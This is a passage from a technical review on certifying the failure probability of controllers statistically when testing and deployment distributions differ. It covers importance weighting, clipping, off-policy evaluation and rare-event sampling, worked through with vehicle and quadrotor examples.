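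On the controller's own states, the expected number of mistakes is exactly $T$ times the error rate. Ross and colleagues prove a similar result for other costs. The total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$ if one wrong action, with the expert taking over afterwards, adds at most $u$ to the cost of the rest of the run. $u$ is small when the expert recovers quickly from the controller's mistakes, but it can be as large as $T$, the length of the run.

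Their training method, DAgger, runs the current controller, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the controller reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. This brings the training states closer to those the controller reaches in use. Each retraining also changes $d_\pi$, which is another reason to certify the finished controller on new runs.

### Simulator and real machine

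A simulator with the wrong friction can produce a different outcome from the same state. This is a *conditional shift*, a change in the probability of failure in a given state, and matching the starting states does not remove it.

The total variation bound still works if the tester applies it to whole runs instead of states. If, from every state, the simulator's distribution of the next state is within $\tau$ of the real one, then the distributions of runs with $T$ steps differ by at most $T\tau$. With $\tau = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the tester would add ten percentage points to the bound. But if the simulator and the machine are both deterministic, an error of a millimetre puts every next state in a slightly different place. The distance is then 1, its maximum, and the bound is uninformative however good the simulator is. The tester also rarely has a way to measure $\tau$ on a real machine.

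*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) alternates between training a controller and verifying it statistically over a stated operating region. For a simulated quadrotor, the verified region was 224 times as large as one verified by mathematical proof. The paper also reports that its controllers outperformed the alternatives in physical experiments, some with severe disturbances. Those experiments are evidence about the real machine, but they do not extend the statistical guarantee to it. Even in simulation, if the samples were uniform over the larger region, a 1% failure probability would allow the controller to fail from every state in a part as large as the region verified by proof.

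### Certifying one step from a uniform state

Two papers from 2025 chose very different distributions to certify. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) consider systems with unknown dynamics and random disturbances. They draw states uniformly from the safe set and ask whether the system is still in the set one step later.

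Wu and colleagues mainly use a *barrier certificate*, a function that is negative outside the safe set and never negative inside it, and whose value can shrink by at most a fixed factor at each step. If the last condition holds for every safe state and every disturbance, the system can never leave the safe set. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that such functions are appealing because they replace a condition on whole trajectories with one that engineers can check state by state. But a sample includes only some of the states, so in most of their examples Wu and colleagues aim to show, with 99.9999% confidence, that from at least 95% of the safe set by volume, the system stays safe for one step with probability at least 95%.

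For systems with two state variables, this takes 15,053 pairs of a state and a disturbance. The sample size depends on the number of coefficients in the barrier function, although the paper describes it as independent of the system's dimension. In the examples, the number of coefficients doubles with each added state variable, and the sample size rises to 114,253 for systems with seven.

A second version tries 45 disturbances on each of 3,764 states. The number 45 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose here too. The proof has already shown that at least 95% of states each have at least an 80% chance of surviving all 45 disturbances. For those states, each disturbance must be harmless with probability at least $0.80^{1/45}$, or 99.5%, so the same samples support a stronger bound than the 95% that the paper derives.

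The abstract adds that the guarantee "can be applied recursively at each time step" to cover longer periods. Applying it this way needs care, because the state is generally no longer uniformly distributed after one step. Suppose the safe set is the interval from 0 to 1. From any state at or above 0.05, the system moves to a random point in the set below 0.05, and from any state below 0.05 it leaves the set. The one-step guarantee holds for uniformly drawn states, since 95% of them are certain to stay safe for a step. Yet every run leaves the safe set within two steps, because any run still in the set after the first step is in the other 5%.

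The guarantee would extend to longer runs if the state stayed uniformly distributed over the safe set. The 15,053 pairs also show that a uniformly drawn state leads out of the set in one step with probability at most 0.25%, so under this assumption a run of 100 steps would leave with probability at most 25%. In the paper's first example, the state tends to drift towards the centre of a disc-shaped safe set, so later steps should be safer than the first, but the certificate does not account for this drift.

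To check that example, Wu and colleagues drew a million more states uniformly and simulated 1,000 next steps from each. Every step stayed in the safe set. This strongly supports the claim about one step, but the states came from the same uniform distribution, so the check could not have revealed a problem with the states that a long run visits.

### Certifying whole runs

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) encountered the mismatch in the first half of their method and designed the second half to avoid it. A safety filter monitors an ordinary controller and switches to a cautious one when danger is near. In their simulation, a car has to overtake a slower vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction, and the ordinary controller does not try to avoid either vehicle.

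The filter relies on a learned function that predicts how safe the car will be if the cautious controller takes over. To measure how much this function overestimates safety, the researchers ran the car with an uncorrected filter and took one random state from each of 10,000 runs. They then lowered every prediction by an amount at least as large as about 94% of the overestimates.

The correction makes the filter intervene earlier, so the car encounters different states from those in the calibration sample. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this can break the assumption behind their first guarantee. They trained five filters and tested each in 50 runs. The car crashed or left the road in 46% of runs with the ordinary controller alone, and in 2% to 22% of runs with the filters. The filter with the largest correction performed worst. The researchers suggest that it activated the cautious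 controller too often, in situations that controller had not encountered in training.

In the second half, they leave the finished filter unchanged, draw new starting states independently from what they call the deployment distribution, and count the runs in which the car fails at any point. The controller produces all the later states during the test, so there is no mismatch between starting states and later ones, and the failure probability for runs doesn't have to be derived from one for states.

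Their theorem assigns a Beta distribution to the probability of a safe run after $k$ failures in $N$ runs. This is not literally right, because that probability is a fixed number, but the resulting limits are valid because they match the exact binomial bound. For example, a combination of all five filters failed in 2 of 50 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 12% on its failure probability at 95% confidence.

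In the experiments, the deployment distribution of starting states is uniform over a ten-dimensional box, in which the car's speed ranges from 0.5 to 3 and its heading is within 45 degrees of straight ahead. Only about 2% of these starts have the car within 5 degrees of straight and within 0.25 of its target speed of 2, where one would expect it to be in ordinary driving. A failure probability of 4% over the whole box would therefore be possible even if the car crashed from every one of these ordinary starts.

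## How does importance weighting correct the mismatch, and what does it cost?

Importance weighting weights each failure by the ratio of its state's density under the target distribution $Q$ to its density under the sampling distribution $D$, so that runs from $D$ can certify a failure probability under $Q$. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin grows by a factor equal to the largest weight, and the number of runs needed for a given margin grows by the square of that factor. The tester has to know both densities, and each state must have the same chance of failure under $Q$ as under $D$.

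### The weighting identity

Write $d(s)$ and $q(s)$ for the densities of state $s$ under $D$ and $Q$, and $f(s)$ for the chance that a run from $s$ fails. The *importance weight* of a state is $w(s) = q(s)/d(s)$. Averaging the weight times the failure indicator over $D$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_D[w(s)Z] = \int \frac{q(s)}{d(s)}\, f(s)\, d(s)\,ds = \int q(s) f(s)\,ds = p_Q.$$

The sampling density cancels, leaving the failure probability under the target. The tester can therefore estimate $p_Q$ with the weighted failure fraction

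$$\hat p_w = \frac{w(s_1)Z_1 + \dots + w(s_n)Z_n}{n}.$$

In the vehicle example, test speeds are uniform, so the weight of speed $x$ is its density in use, $10x^9$. A failure at 0.995 counts as 9.56 failures, while one at 0.5 would count as 0.02. The vehicle fails at speeds above 0.99, so a typical sample of 10,000 runs has 100 failures, with an average weight of 9.56. The weighted fraction is then 9.6%, which matches the failure probability in use.

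### States that testing never reaches

The cancellation works only if $d(s)$ is positive wherever $q(s)f(s)$ is positive, which is called the *support condition*. Since nobody knows in advance where the system fails, in practice $D$ has to cover every state that can occur under $Q$.

Suppose the tester draws speeds uniformly between 0 and 0.99. No run fails, so the weighted estimate is zero no matter how many runs the tester adds, but the vehicle in use still fails 9.6% of the time. Weighting cannot correct this because there are no sampled failures to weight.

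*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves that missing support can only lower the expected value of a weighted average of non-negative outcomes. This error is harmless for the paper's lower bound on reward, but it could make an upper bound on failure probability too low.

A tester who knows both densities can detect the gap. The average weight under $D$ equals the probability, under $Q$, of the states $D$ can produce. In the truncated test this is $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%, instead of 100%. Adding the missing 9.6 percentage points to the bound makes the certificate valid again, because this counts every state $D$ cannot produce as a failure.

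### The weighted Hoeffding bound

Let $w_{\max}$ be the largest weight. The product $w(s)Z$ lies between 0 and $w_{\max}$, so Hoeffding's inequality for outcomes with known limits gives

$$p_Q \le \hat p_w + w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. For a chosen margin $\epsilon$, the tester needs

$$n \ge w_{\max}^2\, \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

The largest weight in the vehicle example is 10. With 10,000 runs and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is 0.152, compared with 0.015 for the same number of states drawn from the target distribution. Reducing the margin to 0.015 would take a million uniform runs.

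With several state variables, weighted testing can require an impractical number of runs. If ten independent variables each have a largest weight of 2, the largest weight of the whole state is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Weighted testing then needs over a million times as many runs as direct testing.

The empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil, which uses the sample variance, costs less. For a failure indicator, $Z^2 = Z$, and the weighting identity gives

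$$\mathbb{E}_D[w^2 Z] = \mathbb{E}_Q[wZ] \le w_{\max}\, p_Q.$$

The variance therefore grows by a factor of roughly $w_{\max}$ at most when failures are rare, and so does the number of runs needed in a large sample. In the example, the variance of the weighted indicator is about 0.906. The empirical Bernstein margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.906 \times \ln 200}{10{,}000}} + \frac{7 \times 10 \times \ln 200}{3 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.031 + 0.012 = 0.043.$$

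The Chernoff bound also applies if the tester first divides every weighted indicator by $w_{\max}$. The results then lie between 0 and 1, so by the convexity argument used in Hoeffding's lemma, their moment generating function is no larger than that of a failure indicator with the same mean.

### Is weighting better than multiplying the bound?

A cruder correction needs only the largest weight. Since $q(s)$ is at most $w_{\max}$ times $d(s)$, the failure probability under $Q$ is at most $w_{\max}\, p_D$. The tester can therefore multiply the ordinary certified bound by 10.

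The comparison between the methods depends on where the failures are. The table gives 99% bounds from 10,000 speeds sampled uniformly, for the original controller and for another that fails between speeds 0.70 and 0.75, assuming each sample is typical.

| Method | Fails above 0.99 | Fails between 0.70 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| True failure probability in use | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| 10 times the Hoeffding bound | 25.2% | 65.2% |
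| 10 times the exact binomial bound | 12.6% | 55.3% |
| Weighted Hoeffding | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Weighted empirical Bernstein | 13.9% | 4.4% |
| Weighted Chernoff | 12.8% | 4.7% |
| Hoeffding with 10,000 states from the target | 11.1% | 4.3% |

For the original controller, the crude repair with the exact binomial bound gives the tightest result of the methods that use uniform speeds. That controller's failures all have weights between 9.1 and 10, so treating each weight as 10 loosens the bound only slightly, and using the exact binomial bound compensates for this. The second controller fails at speeds that are less common in use than in testing, so its failures have weights below 0.8. Importance weighting uses these weights, while the crude repair still multiplies the failures by 10.

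Weighted Hoeffding is a poor choice in both columns. A tester who expects few failures would do better with the Chernoff or empirical Bernstein version, but should choose the bound before seeing the data. Computing all the bounds and reporting the smallest is valid only if the tester divides $\delta$ among them.

### Clipping the largest weights

When a few states have very large weights, the tester can *clip* them by replacing $w$ with $\min(w, c)$ for some level $c$. The margin then depends on $c$ instead of $w_{\max}$. However, the clipped estimate is too low on average, because some failures count for less than they should. An upper bound that ignores this can be false with probability far above $\delta$.

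The tester can correct the bias by adding back the weight that clipping removed. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, calculate this amount for prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It is

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_D[\max(w - c,\, 0)] = 1 - \mathbb{E}_D[\min(w, c)].$$

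Clipping lowers the average of $wZ$ by at most $\Delta_c$, and by exactly that much if every state with a clipped weight fails. A valid certificate is therefore

$$p_Q \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(w(s_i), c)\,Z_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} + \Delta_c.$$

For the controller that fails above 0.99, the three terms are:

| Clipping level | Clipped fraction | Margin | Removed weight | Bound |
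|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no clipping) | 9.6% | 15.2% | 0% | 24.7% |
| 8 | 8.0% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 7.6% | 16.6% | 29.2% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 69.7% | 72.2% |

Wang and Goel point out that $\Delta_1$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Clipping at 1 therefore gives the same 72.2% as adding that distance to the uncorrected certificate.

Clipping gains little here because the weights never exceed 10. It helps much more when the target is mostly uniform but puts a little extra probability on a tiny region, as in an example that Wang and Goel use. Suppose that in use, 1% of states come from a corner that makes up one millionth of the state space, and the rest are uniform. Weights in the corner are about 10,000, so the unclipped Hoeffding margin for 10,000 runs is about 152, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With clipping at 1,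 the margin is 1.5 percentage points and the removed weight adds 1.0 point. If 1% of uniform runs fail, the bound is about 3.5%.

The clipping level must not depend on the failures in the sample used for the bound. A tester who cannot calculate $\Delta_c$ exactly can estimate it from drawn states without running the system, but must then reserve part of $\delta$ for the sampling error.

The tester can also get a safe bound without calculating $\Delta_c$ by bounding the probability of success from below, using $\min(w, c)(1 - Z)$, and subtracting the result from 1. Clipping and missing support both lower the success estimate, which raises the bound on failure. This method has more variance because nearly every run contributes a weight. Without clipping, the empirical Bernstein bound for the original controller rises from 13.9% to 16.9%.

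### Self-normalised weights

Sometimes the tester knows the target density only up to a constant factor. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ makes the constant cancel:

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{w(s_1)Z_1 + \dots + w(s_n)Z_n}{w(s_1) + \dots + w(s_n)}.$$

This *self-normalised* estimate always lies between 0 and 1, while the ordinary weighted fraction can exceed 1. It usually has lower variance, but it is biased towards the failure probability under $D$. For example, when $n = 1$, the single weight cancels and the estimate is $Z_1$, whose average is $p_D$.

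If the system fails more often in use than in testing, the bias makes the estimate too low, which can make an upper bound on failure too low as well. If it fails less often in use, the estimate is too high, which is safer. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. In the vehicle example, the estimate averages 1% with one run and about 9.2% with 100. With 10,000 runs, the average is within 0.01 percentage points of the true 9.6%.

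Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to this estimate, because all the terms share a random denominator. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) use the estimate to derive a lower confidence bound on a decision rule's average reward. They subtract a margin from the estimate, then multiply the result by a factor that is 1 when the tested rule and the new rule coincide and shrinks as they diverge. Treating success as the reward would turn this into an upper bound on the failure probability. But the theorem assumes that each case has exactly one correct action, as in classification, so as it stands it does not cover a braking test.

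### Effective sample size

A common summary of the cost of weighting is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(w(s_1) + \dots + w(s_n)\right)^2}{w(s_1)^2 + \dots + w(s_n)^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. For 10,000 uniform speeds it is about 1,900, so the self-normalised estimate should be about as precise as one from 1,900 speeds met in use. Another version, from *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), uses relative entropy instead of squared weights and gives about 2,460.

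These figures depend only on the weights, not on where the system fails. For the controller that fails above 0.99, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 1,100 target states, because the failures have the largest weights. It would also be wrong to put 1,900 into Hoeffding's formula because, as Kuzborskij and colleagues note, the effective sample size is itself random and does not easily lead to a finite-sample guarantee.

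The more serious problem is that the sample may contain none of the states with large weights. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an example of how misleading this can be. Suppose a system has a million possible states, all equally likely in testing. In use, one state occurs half the time, and the others share the remaining half equally. The frequent state has a weight of about 500,000, and every other state has a weight of 0.5.

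A test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing the special state. If the test misses it, all the weights in the sample are equal, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000. If the system fails only in the special state, the ordinary and self-normalised estimates are then both zero, although the true failure probability in use is 50%.

The certificates are more reliable. The weighted Hoeffding margin is in the thousands, so that bound is uninformative. Clipping at 1 gives a bound of 51.5%, close to the true failure probability, because $\Delta_1$ includes the half of the target that the sample missed. The tester could also detect the problem from the average weight, which is 0.5 in the sample instead of 1.

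### How many samples does a good estimate need?

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the answer often depends on the relative entropy of the target with respect to the sampling distribution,

$$L = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln w(s)].$$

If $\ln w$ is close to this average for most states drawn from $Q$, a weighted average becomes accurate at around $e^L$ samples. With far fewer samples, even the average weight is probably well below 1. They prove matching results for the self-normalised estimate.

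Suppose a state consists of 100 switches, each on with probability 0.5 in testing and 0.7 in use. Chatterjee and Diaconis use these numbers in an example.

| Measure of mismatch | Value |
|---|---|
| $e^L$ | about 3,700 |
| Average squared weight under $D$ | about 2.8 million |
| Largest weight | about $4 \times 10^{14}$ |

The first figure is only a rough guide, because $\ln w$ typically varies by about 4 in this example, which changes the weight by a factor of about 50. It still suggests that a useful estimate might take between a hundred and a few hundred thousand runs. A Hoeffding certificate with a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence would take about $4 \times 10^{33}$ runs, because it must account for states that have huge weights but almost never occur and hardly affect a typical estimate.

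For rare failures, a small absolute error is not enough. An estimate of zero is within one percentage point of a true value of 0.5%, but it is useless for comparing systems. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore give a second result, which replaces $Q$ with the distribution of failing states encountered in use. In the vehicle example, the first formula gives $e^L \approx 4$ and the second gives about 100. One hundred uniform runs produce one failure on average, and they have a 37% chance of producing none.

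In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show exactly when the ratio of the estimate to the true probability approaches 1 as failures become rarer. For a failing state $s$ drawn from the target, $w(s)/(n p_Q)$ must approach zero, so each failure that matters in use must contribute negligibly to the estimate. In the vehicle test with 10,000 runs, one failure contributes about 1% of the total. This condition also requires the expected number of failures in the sample, $n p_D$, to grow without limit.

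Testers often judge a weighted estimate by its sample variance, which Chatterjee and Diaconis prove is unreliable. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the variance estimate will probably look small enough, whatever the two distributions are. In the example with 100 switches, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples and was a misleading measure of the actual error. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance, but it avoids this problem because its last term contains the largest weight.

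They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated draws of states, and accepting the sample size only when this average is small, for example below 1%. The check needs no runs of the system, and it correctly flagged small samples in the switch example. But they acknowledge that it fails in the example with a million states, so it cannot replace a known limit on the weights.

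### Weights along a run

If testing and use differ only in the distribution of starting states, each run has the same weight as its starting state. Given that state, the rest of the run has the same probability in testing and in use, so this probability cancels out of the weight.

The cost is much higher when the controller changes too. Suppose the old controller $\pi_b$ and the new controller $\pi_e$ both choose actions at random, and write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that controller $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the starting distribution is the same, the weight of a run with $T$ steps is

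$$\frac{\pi_e(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\pi_b(a_1 \mid s_1)} \times \dots \times \frac{\pi_e(a_T \mid s_T)}{\pi_b(a_T \mid s_T)}.$$

The probabilities of moving from one state to the next cancel in the importance weight, so the tester needs no model of the machine. A developer can then use records of an old controller to estimate how a new one would perform, without the risk of running it. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

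Small differences per step multiply quickly. Suppose the old controller chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one takes the first action 90% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. After 20 steps the largest weight is about 127,000, and a million recorded runs have an effective sample size of only about 50. Even if the weight grows by at most 10% per step, the largest weight is nearly 14,000 after 100 steps.

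The method also requires the old controller to randomise. If it always takes the same action in a given state, its records contain nothing about what happens after any other action, and the support condition fails if the new controller would act differently there. Most machine controllers are deterministic, so their old runs usually can't certify a replacement.

### What the 2015 comparison found

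Thomas and colleagues measured how much the choice of bound matters when weights multiply. They used a simplified version of mountain-car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. From 100,000 recorded runs of 20 steps under a mediocre policy, they computed lower bounds on the average reward of a better policy. They scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

The average weighted reward was 0.191 and the largest in the data was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. The published bounds imply about 1.5 billion, although the paper's text gives $10^{9.4}$, or 2.5 billion. A ratio of less than 2.9 per step is enough to reach 1.5 billion over 20 steps.

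Their new bound clips each weighted reward at a level $c$ and then applies the empirical Bernstein inequality. Write $Y_i$ for the clipped values and $V_Y$ for their sample variance. When every run has the same clipping level, the bound is

$$\text{average reward} \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i - \sqrt{\frac{2V_Y \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Clipping lowers the mean, which is safe for a lower bound, so there is no need to add anything back. To choose $c$, they set aside a twentieth of the runs and computed the bound from the rest. The best level for the mountain car was around 100. They compared four bounds at 95% confidence:

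| Method | Lower bound on average reward |
|---|---|
| Chernoff-Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein without clipping | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Clipped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The weighted Hoeffding bound (Chernoff-Hoeffding) is nearly six million below the quantity it bounds, which cannot be negative. Anderson's bound, which Vincent and colleagues also used for average costs, depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one. It gives a meaningful answer here but requires all the runs to come from the same policy. The clipped bound also works with runs from several policies.

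Thomas and colleagues then used a simulator of website visitors, trained on data from a large company. At each of 20 steps, a policy chose between two types of advertisement. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With two million recorded runs, the clipped method certified at least 0.077 clicks for the new policy at 95% confidence, just enough to show an improvement. With five million runs, the bound rose to 0.0803. The Chernoff-Hoeffding bound never rose above −22.

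Millions of runs are practical for the website, which has hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but they would not be for a robot. The developer also cannot simply reverse the lower bound to limit a failure probability, because clipping would then push the bound in the unsafe direction. Instead, the developer would have to define the reward as success and subtract the lower bound from 1.

### Risk control under shift in 2026

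Recent papers apply weighting to *risk control*, choosing a system setting, such as an alarm threshold, so that the average loss stays below a target. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, study the case where the tester selects from $m$ candidate settings and a stricter setting does not always reduce the loss.

For losses between 0 and 1 and known weights up to $w_{\max}$, they prove that the expected loss under the target distribution exceeds the chosen level by at most

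$$w_{\max}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}}\right)$$

plus a term that shrinks exponentially with $n$. The last candidate must also have an expected loss sufficiently far below the target level. With 100 candidates, 10,000 samples and no shift, the displayed excess is 1.8 percentage points. With a largest weight of 10, it is 17.8 points, and removing the increase takes 100 times as many samples, just as with weighted Hoeffding. The number of candidates matters much less, as in the theorem of Karg and colleagues.

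This result limits the loss on average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, so it is not a certificate with a confidence level. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) shows how large the difference can be, using ordinary prediction sets without a shift. With 500 samples and a target error rate of 10%, a standard method that controls only the average has a 48% chance of producing sets whose true error rate exceeds 10%.

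Hultberg and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk never exceeds the target level at any sample size, and the guarantee covers all sample sizes at once, like a confidence sequence. Their method extends to a known shift by including the importance weights in the margin. It requires a loss that never increases as the prediction set gets larger, but the method of Aldirawi and colleagues does not.

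Weighting becomes harder still when each new controller changes the data collected for the next one, as in the example of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) construct weights for this setting and prove an upper bound on their estimate's variance that is no larger than that of ordinary importance weighting. They select only policies whose upper confidence bound on risk is below the target. But the stated confidence is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples, so the result does not give a certificate for a fixed number of runs.

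## Can sampling where failures are likely give a tighter certificate?

Sampling where failures are likely can give a tighter certificate for failures the tester has already located, but it makes unknown failures harder to rule out because it leaves fewer runs for the rest of the state space. In *rare-event sampling*, the tester draws risky states more often than they occur in use, then reweights the results to match the target distribution.

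### The ideal sampling distribution

A weighted failure fraction is most precise when every run contributes the same amount to it. If the starting state determines the outcome, the tester could achieve this by drawing only failing states, in proportion to how often they occur in use. The sampling density would be

$$d^*(s) = \frac{q(s)\,Z(s)}{p_Q},$$

where $Z(s)$ is the failure indicator. Every run then fails and has weight $q(s)/d^*(s) = p_Q$, so the weighted fraction equals the true failure probability after a single run.

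O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, note that nobody can use this distribution, because it requires $p_Q$. It also requires knowing exactly which states fail. For the vehicle that fails at speeds above 0.99, the ideal test draws only those speeds and gives each a weight of 0.096. Calculating that weight requires already knowing the failure probability.

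Sampling from a wrong guess at the ideal distribution can do worse than sampling from the target. If the tester believed that failures began at 0.995 and drew only higher speeds, the weighted fraction would always be 4.9% instead of 9.6%. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

### The defensive mixture

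The standard protection is to keep drawing some states from the target. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that this bounds the weights. The tester draws a share $\alpha$ of the states from a distribution $R$ concentrated on the risky region, and the remaining $1-\alpha$ from the target $Q$. If $R$ has density $r$, the sampling density is

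$$d(s) = \alpha\, r(s) + (1-\alpha)\, q(s).$$

Since $\alpha\, r(s)$ is never negative, the importance weight satisfies

$$w(s) = \frac{q(s)}{\alpha\, r(s) + (1-\alpha)\, q(s)} \le \frac{q(s)}{(1-\alpha)\, q(s)} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

States outside the risky region, where $r(s) = 0$, have exactly this weight. The largest weight is 2 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100 for $\alpha = 0.99$. The mixture can produce every state that occurs in use, so it always meets the support condition.

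Suppose the risky region has probability 1% under the target, and the tester draws half the states from it, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Inside the region $r(s) = 100\,q(s)$, so each failure there has weight $1/50.5$, or about 0.02. If the system fails everywhere in the region and nowhere else, the variance of the weighted indicator is about 0.0001, compared with 0.0099 under plain sampling.

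*A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) describes the opposite risk, that drawing too large a share of samples from the target brings back the high variance of plain sampling. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses the trade-off for a learned distribution mixed with a fixed one. One part of its variance bound grows as the fixed share increases, while another grows as that share shrinks, because errors in the learned density then matter more.

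Other methods protect the estimate differently. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) mixes in a heavy-tailed distribution and gradually reduces its share during the search. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) learns a mixture of bell curves and constrains their spread so they can all move towards the failures while keeping heavy enough tails.

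Sampling from a wide bell curve can also bound the weights, but the bound is often loose. If the target is a standard bell curve and the tester samples from one centred four standard deviations away and 1.5 times as wide, the largest weight is about 900, and the certificate's margin has to account for weights that large.

### From a search to a certificate

Dietrich and colleagues combine the defensive mixture with a search for the risky region. The search uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that uses past runs to predict the outcome at untested states and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. They label failures 1 and successes 0, so a prediction near 0.5 suggests that a state is near the boundary between failing and safe states.

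At each step, the search usually tests the state with the lowest value of

$$|m(s) - 0.5| - \kappa\,\sigma(s),$$

where $m(s)$ is the prediction, $\sigma(s)$ its uncertainty, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the search favours unfamiliar states. With a chosen probability it tests a random state instead, to avoid getting stuck in one place. The researchers then enclose the states predicted to fail in a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, and use the uniform distribution over it as $R$. The polytope may include safe states. For scattered failures, they suggest fitting a separate polytope to each cluster.

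They then draw $n$ new states from the mixture and apply the empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil. Writing $V_w$ for the sample variance of the weighted indicators, they prove that

$$p_Q \le \hat p_w + \sqrt{\frac{2V_w \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. The formula displayed in their theorem places the largest weight differently, but this is the form their proof reaches.

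In the braking test, the true failure probability is about 0.845%, estimated from 100 million plain runs. The failures lie in a small region near the boundary of the set that is safe under the simplified model. As the number of runs $n$ grew, the gap between the weighted bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$, while the gap for the exact binomial bound with plain sampling shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The choice of $\alpha$ made little difference to the rate.

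The bound shrinks at the faster rate only while its last term dominates. Runs from the target share mostly end without a failure, so the weighted outcomes still vary and the square-root term never disappears. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 99% confidence, the square-root term becomes larger than the last term after about 800,000 runs, even if the search found exactly the right region.

The table gives the margins in percentage points at this failure probability and 99% confidence. It assumes a perfect search and a typical sample, and doesn't count the runs used for the search.

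| Runs | Exact binomial, plain sampling | Weighted, $\alpha = 0.15$ | Weighted, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

With 1,000 runs, weighting makes the certificate worse. With a million, it cuts the margin to about a quarter.

The second test was a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. It had to rise above 0.92 metres within the first second of a five-second run, stay above that height, and never exceed 1.5 metres. The target distribution was a bell curve cut off so close to its centre that it was nearly uniform. The test used $\alpha = 0.15$, a million runs and an error level of one in a million.

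The weighted bound was 1.38% and the exact binomial bound was 1.43%, while the true failure probability was about 1.37%. For a typical sample, the formula gives about 1.39% even with a perfect search, and this search missed some failing states, so the reported bound is slightly tighter than expected. Plain sampling would need about seven million runs to reach a bound of 1.39%.

### Do the search runs count?

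The million runs do not include the search, and Dietrich and colleagues do not report how many runs the search took. The bound is valid however many runs the search took and however poor it was, because the mixture is fixed before certification begins and the certification runs are new. The tester must also choose $\alpha$ before the certification runs.

The length of the search does affect the comparison with plain sampling. A few thousand search runs hardly matter next to a million certification runs. But with 10,000 certification runs and $\alpha = 0.15$, the weighted margin is only slightly smaller than the plain one, and a tester could match it by adding about 3,000 plain runs. A search of more than about 3,000 runs would therefore cancel the advantage.

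A simpler method, without weighting, is to count every state in the risky region found by the search as a failure and do all the certification runs on the other states. If the region contains exactly the 0.845% of states that fail, 10,000 runs on the other states without a failure give a bound of 0.89% at 99% confidence. The margin is 0.05 percentage points, less than a quarter of the margin with weighting. The bound is looser if the region includes many safe states, because it counts the region's whole probability as failure.

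### Failures the search missed

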